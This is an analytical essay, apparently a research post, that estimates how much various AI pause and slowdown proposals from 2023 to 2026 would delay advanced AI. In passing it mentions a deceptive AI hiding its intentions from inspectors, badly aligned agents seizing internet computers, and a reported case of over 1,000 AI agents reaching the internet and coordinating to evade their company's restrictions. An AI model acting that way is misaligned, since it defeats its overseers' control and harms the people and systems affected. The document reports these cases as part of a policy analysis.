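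A faster final stage is not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose safety researchers learned nothing during the one-year pause. The company would spend an extra year with a fairly weak model, then less time with each of the stronger and more dangerous ones. In Gan's example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent. But a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company would then spend the extra year with a model that is too dangerous.

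This result assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. If moving twice as fast made each move twice as dangerous, the same one-year pause would increase the risk. The argument about overhang therefore depends on how much danger the extra speed adds, which nobody has measured.

There is little historical evidence that a technology jumps ahead after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that stalled and then advanced rapidly, and found no clear cases. The closest, raised in the forum discussion of the post, were land speed records, where the catch-up didn't last, and the American navy between the world wars, though no other great power's navy followed that pattern. This is only mild evidence about AI, since few older technologies relied on an input that improved as fast as AI chips do.

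The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would also mean less investment in chips and research and fewer people entering the field. A sharp jump is likely only if the pause holds back one input while all the others keep growing. This is a good defense of a broad pause, but it is weaker for a ban on training alone, because companies that can still sell their existing models will keep buying chips to run them.

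The length of the delay also depends on how a pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a limit on AI could disappear suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightened a government into repealing it. Raising the limit gradually would spread the catch-up over several years and add some delay. The AI Futures Project compares unused chips to "dry tinder" and worries about them most under international agreements, which can last longest and so leave the largest stockpile.

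### When only one country pauses

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI. According to the statement, companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By September, China was calling such proposals a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported.

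If the leading country pauses alone, advanced AI arrives as soon as either country builds it:

delay gained = min(leader's arrival after the pause, rival's arrival) − T

where min means the earlier of the two dates and T is the no-pause arrival date. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader could build advanced AI today but pauses for three years, and the rival builds it in one. The world gains one year. For the remaining two years of the pause, the rival has advanced AI and the leader does not. If the leader had still been six months away when it paused, the world would gain only six months.

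The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would soon have less to copy.

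Gan's paper on agreements turns this into a formula. The rival's own research closes the gap at a steady rate, while copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains each month. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, then

months to catch up = ln(1 + u) / δ

If China relied entirely on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in about six months. For that to take twelve months, copying would have to account for about 80 percent of China's progress. The share would have to be 94 percent for a four-month gap to take twelve months to close, and 58 percent for an eight-month gap. Gan infers these shares from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and nobody has measured them directly.

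A pause by the leader can delay advanced AI even if a rival takes the lead. In Gan's numerical example, a rival overtakes a leader that pauses for three years, but the leader still builds advanced AI first, in month 39.6. The rival slows down once it is ahead, because it has nobody to copy and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's. The pause therefore delays advanced AI by almost 22 months, although the rival is ahead for much of that time and could use its lead. A rival with more chips or better researchers would finish sooner.

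The AI Futures Project is more cautious and expects a pause by the United States alone to gain at most about a year. It recommends that the country speed up again if China is about to take a decisive lead. Better security could extend that year. In Gan's example, the leader gains almost three more months if the rate of copying is halved, and a month and a half if the rival's own research slows by a quarter. Restricting chip exports may help less than supporters hope, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress.

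The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. With Gan's numbers, it stays ahead if it uses about 0.9 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, instead of the usual 50 percent. If it uses 0.5 percent, the rival could overtake it after about 20 months.

### A less careful developer

A pause can delay advanced AI and still increase the risk of catastrophe. On the illustrative risk curve, which falls by about a tenth each year, a one-year delay has no benefit if the developer who finishes first is 11 percent more likely to cause a catastrophe than the leader would have been on the same date. Suppose the leader would build advanced AI in two years, with a risk of 32.7 percent, but pauses, and a rival builds it in three years instead. If the rival were as careful as the leader, the risk would fall to 29.6 percent. If the rival's AI were 50 percent more dangerous than that,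 the risk would be 44.4 percent, almost 12 points higher than without the pause. If two countries were level, a pause by the more careful one would gain no time and would only mean that the less careful one built advanced AI.

Small organizations and companies, as well as foreign governments, could be the less careful developers. McAleese worries that cheap, powerful chips would let many small organizations build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team and would be hard for inspectors to find. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely from home.

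Rules that make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe could still raise the total chance that either it or its rival causes one. Gan finds this effect with two rules, a monthly limit on risk and a requirement that AI researchers use only older models to help them. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, which lets the rival catch up when AI is already very powerful.

A short pause by one country does much better in the same model. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A one-year pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent from a one-year pause by both. But these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7 percent under that assumption, but 79 percent if each country's AI remains dangerous until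 that country finishes too.

The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government. If they race ahead, China might almost immediately steal their new models. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes most powerful. This is a strong argument for better security, but a pause adds to the lead only if companies use the time to protect their models.

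### A pause that outlasts its purpose

A pause could also last too long. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that government restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He thought this could happen through an explicit ban, repeated extensions of a temporary one, or rules too strict for anyone to meet. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant.

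Barnett gave two reasons why AI might follow this pattern. First, if companies had to prove that a system was safe, they might fail for decades, because a deceptive AI could hide its intentions even from close inspection. Second, the hardware overhang would grow with every year of the pause. Governments might keep extending the pause to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that ending it would cause, and each extension would make the eventual jump larger.

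But some moratoria have ended quickly, including the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. David Manheim doubted that a policy would survive indefinitely once people agreed it was no longer needed, though Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He also wanted permanent strict rules for dangerous systems, with exceptions for those that experts judged safe. Under such rules, a long delay would be a failure only if regulators kept refusing systems that were actually safe.

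Barnett's estimate is a personal judgment from 2023, and later events have not shown whether it is right. Open-ended pauses have become easier to propose. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, asked in November for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. These exemptions would make the pause less disruptive, which might make it easier to leave in place.

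How bad a permanent pause would be depends on what the future looks like without advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, Alexander guesses that AI has about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world. He thinks that if nobody ever builds it, there is more than a 50 percent chance that humanity will be dead or in severe decline within a century. His estimate is much higher than McAleese's figure of about 8 percent for other new technologies, partly because it includes political and economic decay.

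### How much surveillance would a long ban need?

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied to Hendrycks that enforcing his pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Barnett had made a similar argument in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so about a decade of progress would cancel out even a tenfold rise in the cost of chips. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas. He concluded that stopping AI progress for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state that monitored research and restricted publication.

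This objection is much stronger against a ban on research, or a ban lasting several decades, than against a few years without large training runs. Today such runs need huge data centers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so inspectors can watch buildings and supply chains instead of private citizens. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies and whistleblower protections should be enough for a pause within the United States.

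Under an agreement between rival powers, inspectors might have to install devices that monitor data-center networks, and they would have to look for "dark compute", or unmonitored chips outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments wanted to pause before such methods were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time is enough to deter either country from starting one, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the agreement. But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. The figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for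 illustration, but they show that a treaty needs far less monitoring to make cheating unattractive than to make it almost impossible.

Both standards become harder to meet as more efficient training lets companies use smaller sites, which inspectors would have to search too. Alexander thinks governments would give up before this led to a world dictatorship, because voters who dislike AI would still refuse to let anyone restrict their laptops. In 2023 he tried an online forecasting tool that predicted runaway AI progress in 2040. Even with drastic limits on computing power, he couldn't push the date past 2070. If he is right, a ban would more likely collapse than become permanent, and it would collapse when many people could build advanced AI.

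## What do the main pause proposals assume about arrival dates?

Most people who propose a pause don't say when they think advanced AI would otherwise arrive. The AI Futures Project is the main exception. Others imply that the danger is close, or rely on arguments that would apply to almost any arrival date.

### Six months in 2023

The signers of the open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies didn't agree to it quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill against new data centers, reproduces part of the letter. In that part, the signers worried about minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but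 they gave no date more specific than "eventually".

If the six-month pause proposed in March 2023 had banned only the building of advanced AI, it would not have delayed its arrival. Advanced AI had still not arrived in December 2026, so a ban that began in March 2023 would have had to last more than three and a half years to delay it by even a day. A ban on large training runs might also have slowed the work that leads to advanced AI. If, for illustration, 90 percent of ordinary progress had continued during the pause or been made up afterward, advanced AI would arrive about 18 days later than it otherwise will.

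Few of the signers seem to have wanted a pause of exactly six months. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organizers of the forum debate later that year couldn't find anyone to defend one, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander describes the six-month pause as a compromise among people who wanted different things.

Some supporters wanted a "surgical" pause just before dangerous AI, lasting only as long as their lead over rivals allowed. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. Like any triggered pause, this gains the same time whether dangerous AI is due in 2027 or 2047, so supporters don't need to forecast the date years ahead, but they do need to know how far behind the rival is. Others wanted a total stop and hoped to gain a few decades. Alexander tested that hope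 against an explicit date when he tried, and failed, to push a forecast of 2040 past 2070.

Belrose, who opposed a pause, based his argument on when a rival would catch up. He argued that progress in countries outside the pause would set a deadline for ending it, and that pressure to lift it would grow as those countries got closer. But Manheim later wrote that Belrose had persuaded him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, especially about how hard alignment would be. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and arrival dates mattered much less to the disagreement.

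### Treaties with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty that puts all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a limit as low as about eight of the best 2024 chips. The treaty would also ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods, and it has no end date. They suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent, which would probably take decades.

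Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can predict when superintelligence would arrive, and their argument doesn't depend on a prediction. If building it would be fatal in any year, the date affects only how soon their proposed treaty has to start. The length of the delay hardly depends on the date either, because a treaty that restricts both chips and research is close to a freeze. Suppose the treaty lasts 25 years and a fifth of ordinary progress carries over. In the illustrative example, where advanced AI is 2, 6 or 15 years away, the treaty delays it by 23, 20 and 20 years respectively. The expected delay is 20.9 years, compared with 20 for someone certain of the latest date.

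The case for a pause depends almost entirely on the premise about danger, so an earlier forecast won't persuade people who reject that premise. Anyone who puts the risk at a few percent would see a 20-year wait for better medicine as a very large sacrifice. Timing does matter in one respect, because if governments needed three years to agree on the treaty, it would come too late to help in the 2-year scenario.

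A later public statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, as well as strong public support. The signers give no arrival date either, but the date matters more for this policy, because a ban that lets other work continue gains time only if superintelligence would have arrived before the consensus did.

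The AI researcher David Krueger called in November 2026 for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. Under his plan, described in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger 2026), chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train AI and switch to "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. He and 26 other researchers estimate in a paper that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If that is right, his plan would have a lower carry-over share than a ban on training runs alone, because companies couldn't stockpile training chips while they waited, though they could still look for better algorithms. His case for acting now rests on a growing cybersecurity crisis and on public opinion, so it doesn't depend on a particular forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

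### From 2030 to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) gives both dates needed to calculate a delay. It puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 without action, or in 2040 if the United States and China make a verified agreement. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the plan would spread development over perhaps ten years instead of one.

If we read the plan as a moratorium that ends in 2040, it gains ten years if superintelligence was due in 2030, as the plan assumes. It gains four years if superintelligence was due in 2036, and none if it was due after 2040. If superintelligence was due in 2028, the plan would gain twelve years, but only if the two governments reached their agreement before then. In the illustrative example, a ban on advanced AI until 2040 would last about thirteen years and gain 11, 7 or 0 years, depending on the arrival date, or 5.4 on average.

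That reading probably understates the delay, because the plan also slows the work leading up to superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the slowdown starts at the beginning of 2027 and that AI makes three years' worth of ordinary progress in the thirteen years to 2040. If superintelligence had been due in 2036, six years' worth of work would remain in 2040, and superintelligence would arrive in 2046. The delay is again ten years, and it would be the same if superintelligence had been due in 2045.

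Which reading is more accurate depends on what governments would do if AI turned out to be far away. They might relax the limits, which would shorten the delay. A large stock of chips would also speed up the remaining work. The AI Futures Project worried that a failed agreement could lead to a sudden race, so it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop either country from keeping its chips and racing.

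Kokotajlo told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it would bring. That argument holds for any arrival date, but the plan gains ten years only if its 2030 forecast is roughly right, or if the slowdown also holds back most of the work leading up to superintelligence.

### Preparing to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government to work with other countries on tools that could control the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, identifies three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down would help.

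"Close" implies an early date without giving one. For the narrower milestone of automated AI research, IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI can do more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. If the tools took three years to develop, they would be ready by METR's date but not by the companies'. An earlier arrival makes the request more urgent, but it also makes the tools more likely to come too late.

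The request would not delay AI by itself, because governments would still have to decide to use the tools. Its expected benefit is the probability that they would use them in time, multiplied by the length of the resulting delay.

A week or so after the letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the United States to slow its own companies:

- Stop all improvement of leading models for a time, including models that companies use only internally.
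- Require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for making AI more capable.
- Let companies use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Limit the risk each company may create, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

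The group openly uses arrival dates to decide when to start slowing AI development. Its members' median dates for the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, ranged from 2027 to 2030. All of them would slow development aggressively once AI reached that milestone. They disagreed about whether to do so immediately, partly because their forecasts differed. Some thought an immediate aggressive slowdown would clearly help, while others thought it would help slightly or make little difference. All of them wanted to try a moderate slowdown at once to gain experience.

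The group expects domestic rules to gain about a year at most, because China would catch up. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2027, researchers could use that year to study very capable systems. If it arrives in 2030, a strict pause now would gain a similar amount of time, but researchers would have weaker systems to study, and the pause might use up the American lead before the most dangerous stage.

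The nine-month rule requires the least agreement about arrival dates. It slows AI research by keeping researchers from using the newest models, so it has a large effect only if those models would have greatly sped up progress. A company that doubts AI can rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have little effect on its work, so it has less reason to oppose the rule.

IFP also wants a policy that people with different forecasts could accept. It proposes defining which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to slow down by moving staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses for existing AI. IFP stresses that even with this slowdown, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

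Nobody can calculate the delay from this plan yet, because IFP has not chosen the thresholds or said how long the restrictions would last. If AI research never reached a threshold, the slowdown would never start, and the plan would impose almost no burden. If AI advanced quickly, the thresholds would have to leave a wide margin for the government to respond. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a government took 21 months to respond after AI crossed a threshold, AI could by then complete tasks eight times as long.

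### A permanent ban and a temporary pause in one bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and introduced it later that month. The bill contains a permanent ban and a conditional pause, which would affect arrival dates in very different ways.

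Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban covers AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors call this superintelligence, but both definitions are close to what "advanced AI" means here. The relevant date is therefore the arrival of advanced AI, which will probably come before AI far beyond the human level.

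If the ban held, American companies would never build advanced AI, but the worldwide delay would last only until a country outside the ban built it. The AI Futures Project's estimate for a domestic slowdown suggests a gain of about a year at most if China continued alone. The sponsors recognize this problem, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would work with the State Department to seek international agreements.

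The conditional pause would stop work on systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. Stan writes that it would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

While the permanent ban was in force, this pause would delay only weaker AI, because the ban would still stop companies from building advanced AI after the pause ended. The pause would affect when advanced AI arrives if Congress passed it without the ban, or later repealed the ban. If the pause then lasted two years, an invented figure, and other countries paused too, it would delay advanced AI by at least six months under the AI Futures Project's November forecast and by less than a month under Ord's.

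The length of this pause depends on how quickly officials hire staff and write rules, and neither depends on how close advanced AI is. An administration that disliked the pause could end it sooner by rushing out weak rules, while one that liked it could take years to write them. If advanced AI is far off, the pause would still keep people from getting better ordinary systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but some of those breakthroughs might need models above the limit.

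The sponsors' case for the bill doesn't include an arrival date. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes recent failures of control. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had reached the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. Sanders compares the situation to racing toward a cliff, which implies that the danger is near without indicating how near. These incidents are good evidence that companies already have trouble controlling AI, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will outperform people in most domains, and the delay from the bill depends on that timing.

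Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Others objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

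President Trump opposes strict limits because he sees AI as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said that week, and he claimed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". This argument also depends on arrival dates, both American and Chinese. An American pause would let China finish first only if the pause lasted longer than China needed to catch up and build the system. A large American lead would therefore allow a longer pause, and the argument against pausing is strongest if the lead is small.

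### Amodei's extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time, he says, could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models' alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

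This objection applies even to a freeze, which would have gained the full six months. Researchers would have spent the extra months studying GPT-4 and similar models, but would have had no more time with each of the stronger models that followed.

Amodei thinks extra time is much more valuable now, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He also thinks time is short, because AI has been advancing much faster since the summer. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That timeline is explicit, but it is for a particular danger that could come before advanced AI.

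He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels. On the illustrative risk curve, two more years remove only about 18 percent of the remaining risk. He must therefore expect safety research with today's models to reduce risk considerably faster than that curve assumes. His access to Anthropic's models informs his estimate, but he also has a commercial interest in a policy that lets development continue.

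In November, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. None of these reasons depends on a particular arrival date, although the first assumes that an authoritarian state could build AI during the pause.

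He instead proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day version as an experiment. The company had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

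A wait of a given length may not delay advanced AI by the same amount. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the proposed waiting rules would delay it. The 60-to-90-day rule would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by about three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The 14-day rule would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. All of these estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

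In the model, the six-week training delay postpones advanced AI by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the result implies a carry-over share of about 94 percent. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead but hardly change when advanced AI arrives if that company's research continues and its competitors don't wait.

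The longer waiting period would also gain less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying top-expert-dominating AI by one year would take a waiting period of about seven months, close to the nine months in the AI Futures Project's own proposal. The rule would gain less time if AI contributed little to AI research, because waiting for a new model's help would then slow research only slightly.

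Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. He supposes that Anthropic would reach the point of no return after six more generations of models. A 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days, and he considers even this optimistic. The figure is about three times Lifland's four weeks because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. He wants Anthropic to stop developing such AI whatever its competitors do, so a more accurate estimate would not satisfy him.

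Lifland also wants much more than Amodei proposes, though both expect rapid progress soon and they roughly agree about dates. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

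Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risk small. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm. Casar responded to the November essay by repeating that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

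Cappelletti reports that Trump resisted calls for more oversight from Amodei and other technology leaders. Sanders thinks Trump is mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy. That worry would be a reason to oppose a slowdown whether advanced AI was two years away or fifteen.

### The proposals compared

The table assumes that governments or companies carry out each proposal as written. If a proposal gives or implies a date, "early" means that date.

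| Proposal | Kind of pause | Expected arrival | Delay if AI would come early | Delay if AI would come late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, 2023 | Ban on large training runs | No date given | Six months at most | Days or weeks |
| Surgical pause, 2023 debate | Triggered | No date needed | Up to the lead over rivals | The same, if people notice in time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, 2025 | Open-ended, close to a freeze | Unpredictable | 23 years from an illustrative 25-year treaty | 20 years from the same treaty |
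| *AI 2040: Plan A* | International slowdown until 2040 | Superintelligence in 2030 | 10 years | As a moratorium, 4 years if due in 2036 and none after 2040 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Preparation for a later slowdown | Automated AI research is "close" | None by itself | None by itself |
| AI Futures Project's four options | American pause or slowdown | Automated Coder in 2027 to 2030 | About a year at most | About a year at most, perhaps too soon to be useful |
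| IFP's thresholds | Triggered slowdown | No date chosen | Depends on the thresholds | None until AI crosses one |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Permanent American ban | No date given | About a year at most if China continues | Until another country builds it |
| Sanders and Casar's pause, if it stood alone for two years | Conditional ban on large training runs | No date given | At least six months on the November forecast | Less than a month on Ord's forecast |
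| Amodei's 60-to-90-day rule | Repeated short waits | Fully self-improving AI possible in the "near future" | 3.5 to 5 months | Little until AI does much of the research |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | One company delays one model | As above | 2 to 3 days | A few days at most |
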